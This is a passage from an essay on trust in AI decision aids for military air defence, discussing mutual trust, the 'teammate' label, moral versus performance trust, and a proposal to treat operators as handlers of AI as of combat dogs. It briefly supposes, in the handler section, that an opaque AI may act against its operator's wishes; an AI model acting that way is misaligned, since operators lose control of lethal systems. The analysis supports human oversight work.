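When trust runs both ways, the machine also has to judge the person. Centeio Jorge, in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, proposes that a machine's trust in a human affects the human's trust in the machine. Suppose an aid starts asking an officer to confirm everything twice because he has rejected its last three recommendations. If he was right to reject them, he will reasonably conclude that the aid is a poor judge of recommendations, including its own. Centeio Jorge adds that high mutual trust helps a team only when it is appropriate, so the aid's trust in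 the officer needs calibrating too.

### A teammate with nothing to lose

Cohen and colleagues also describe the opposing view. Some researchers think portraying AI as a teammate creates misleading or dangerous expectations, and that designers should present it as a tool or a "supertool".

Trust between teammates depends partly on what they assume about each other. When a petty officer reports a hostile aircraft, the captain knows that the officer is on the same ship, will have to answer for a false report, and would hate to have caused the deaths of airline passengers. The captain therefore has reason to expect him to take care and admit doubt. Software has nothing comparable at stake. If the word "teammate" leads a captain to expect care and candour from it, he will trust it for qualities it does not have.

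Having something at stake does not guarantee accuracy, though. The men on Vincennes had their own lives at stake and still reported that the aircraft was descending when it was not, and fear for their lives may have pushed the Patriot crew towards firing on the Tornado. A radar has nothing at stake, yet crews rely on it sensibly because they know its record. The lack of a stake is therefore no reason to distrust an aid whose performance is well known. But because the aid has no stake, it is better not to call it a "teammate", which invites people to judge it by its supposed motives.

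*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that distinguishes performance trust, which is based on capability and reliability, from moral trust, which is based on sincerity and ethics. The two can conflict. A targeting system that holds back when civilians are near will strike less reliably than one that ignores them, but may deserve more moral trust because of its restraint. Wood accepts that "ethics" is an awkward word to apply to a machine, and doubts that an AI could be sincere at all.

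Misplaced moral trust could be most dangerous when the aid is silent. On a good crew, people speak up when they see a mistake, so a captain can take some comfort from their silence. An aid warns only of the mistakes its designers have prepared it to detect. If it cannot detect that jets are still in the air, its silence before a shot is no evidence that the air is clear, but a captain who thinks of it as a teammate may take that silence as agreement.

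People do not seem to hold a machine responsible just because they accept it as part of a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund alongside a partner labelled either human or AI. The label made little difference to how much they cooperated. Participants described the AI as part of the team, though more a tool than a teammate, and most would not blame it for failures. That may be sensible in a game, but in a command post it would leave all the blame with the humans, including any who followed the aid because they had no time to do otherwise.

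The type of aid also matters. *From Reliability to Fit*, from the US Army War College, argues that reliability is an adequate standard of trust for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle verify an identification and retrain the software if it is wrong. It finds the standard less suitable for language models that help to plan operations. An air-defence crew cannot verify an identification in the seconds before it fires, so being able to do so in principle helps the crew little. But the distinction suggests that calling an aid a teammate is riskiest for planning aids, because software that writes fluent paragraphs about what "we" should do is much easier to mistake for a colleague than a symbol on a radar screen.

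Cohen and colleagues answer that many of the warnings confuse how people perceive an AI with how well people and the AI work together. If they are right, designers can keep most of what is useful in teaming without calling the aid a teammate. An aid can share its workload with the officer, use the information he gives it and time its messages to suit him without a name, a face or the word "I".

### The operator as a handler

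Wood proposes another role for the human, as the handler of a trained animal such as a combat assault dog. The comparison is useful because a dog is opaque and can disobey, yet soldiers trust it with their lives. Wood prefers it to two others in the literature, the child soldier and the centaur. Child soldiers are too unpredictable, and comparing machines to them is too morally loaded. The centaur suggests that human and machine are fused, which obscures that the machine may act against its operator's wishes.

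The proposal rests on the claim that trust comes more from familiarity than from transparency. Dog owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Wood concedes that familiarity does not always make owners better at predicting behaviour and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. But someone who has worked with a system for years may sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is.

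Handlers would therefore work with an AI throughout its life. They would be present while developers trained it, see its early mistakes and try to trick it into making more. In the field they would decide when to let it act on its own and be responsible for what it did. Afterwards they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong. Wood argues that this experience would give handlers reliable "gut feelings", quick enough to use when there is no time to check data or read an explanation.

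That last claim matters most in air defence, and it is doubtful. Suppose an aid wrongly labels one in every hundred lone, descending jets as a missile. A handler who has watched it classify 50 such jets has a 61% chance of never having seen the error. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the handler would need to watch about 300. Seeing it once would not teach the handler to recognise the conditions that produce it. Deliberate attempts to trick the aid would help much more than ordinary use, because they concentrate on the cases where it fails.

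Operators also need feedback if experience is to teach them how far to trust an aid. A dog's handler sees at once that the dog has gone for the wrong person, but an air-defence crew seldom learns so clearly whether its aid was right. The students in Wang and colleagues' infantry experiment misjudged their aid despite repeated use. They had not helped to train it, whereas Wood's handlers would help to train theirs, but the result is still a reason not to assume that familiarity brings accurate trust.

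A dog also gives signs before it misbehaves, such as raised hackles or a refusal to look at its handler, but software gives such signs only if somebody designs them. The symbol that marked the Tornado as a missile presumably looked the same as the symbol for a real missile. A handler with ten seconds to decide would need the display to show that the track was unusual or that its sources disagreed, so familiarity with the system cannot replace a display that shows uncertainty well. Wood accepts that explanations may help a handler who already knows the system, but warns that they could also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's instincts.

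Unlike a dog, software can change overnight. An update might introduce new errors and fix those that handlers had learned to expect, so handlers would need to practise again after every significant update.

The pairing is also hard to arrange. A dog usually works with one handler for years, but crews from several watches share an air-defence console, and Hawley found that Patriot soldiers moved on before they became experts. Few operators could sit beside the developers during a model's training. An easier version would put the real software in a simulator and reward crews for making it fail.

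The comparison works better for decisions that crews make before an attack. Deciding whether to allow automatic fire is like deciding whether to unleash a dog, and a crew may have minutes or hours to do it. A handler who knew that the aid confused descending jets with missiles could keep it in a mode that required approval while a strike group was returning. The handler would then have time to apply knowledge of how the system tends to behave, instead of trying to form a hunch about one symbol.

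Wood also describes how machines differ from dogs. One dog's mistake affects the people near it, but a network can spread one AI's mistake to many weapons at once. A dog may fail from fear or excitement and an AI from bad training data or enemy jamming, so a handler has to watch for different things. Attachment is another risk. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who was in tears when he brought in a damaged robot called Scooby-Doo, and another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. A crew is less likely to grow fond of software in a console, but giving it a name and a voice would make attachment more likely.

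Despite these differences, Wood concludes that handlers should view AI systems as teammates, whether or not the systems are agents. This view is meant to keep handlers cautious, because people who think of an opaque system as a simple tool may forget that it can surprise them. But the experiments on labels provide little evidence that the word "teammate" makes people more cautious, and the work on social loafing suggests that it may make them less so. "Handler" seems the safer word, because it describes the human's duties without attributing any qualities to the machine.

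Comparing the AI to a dog and its operator to a handler also makes responsibility clearer, though not always fairer. Wood would hold the handler responsible for what the AI does, as a dog's handler is for a bite. This is reasonable if the handler took part in training the system, knew its weaknesses and could refuse to use it. Patriot crews in 2003 had no such preparation, and it would be unfair to blame operators in that position as if they were handlers.
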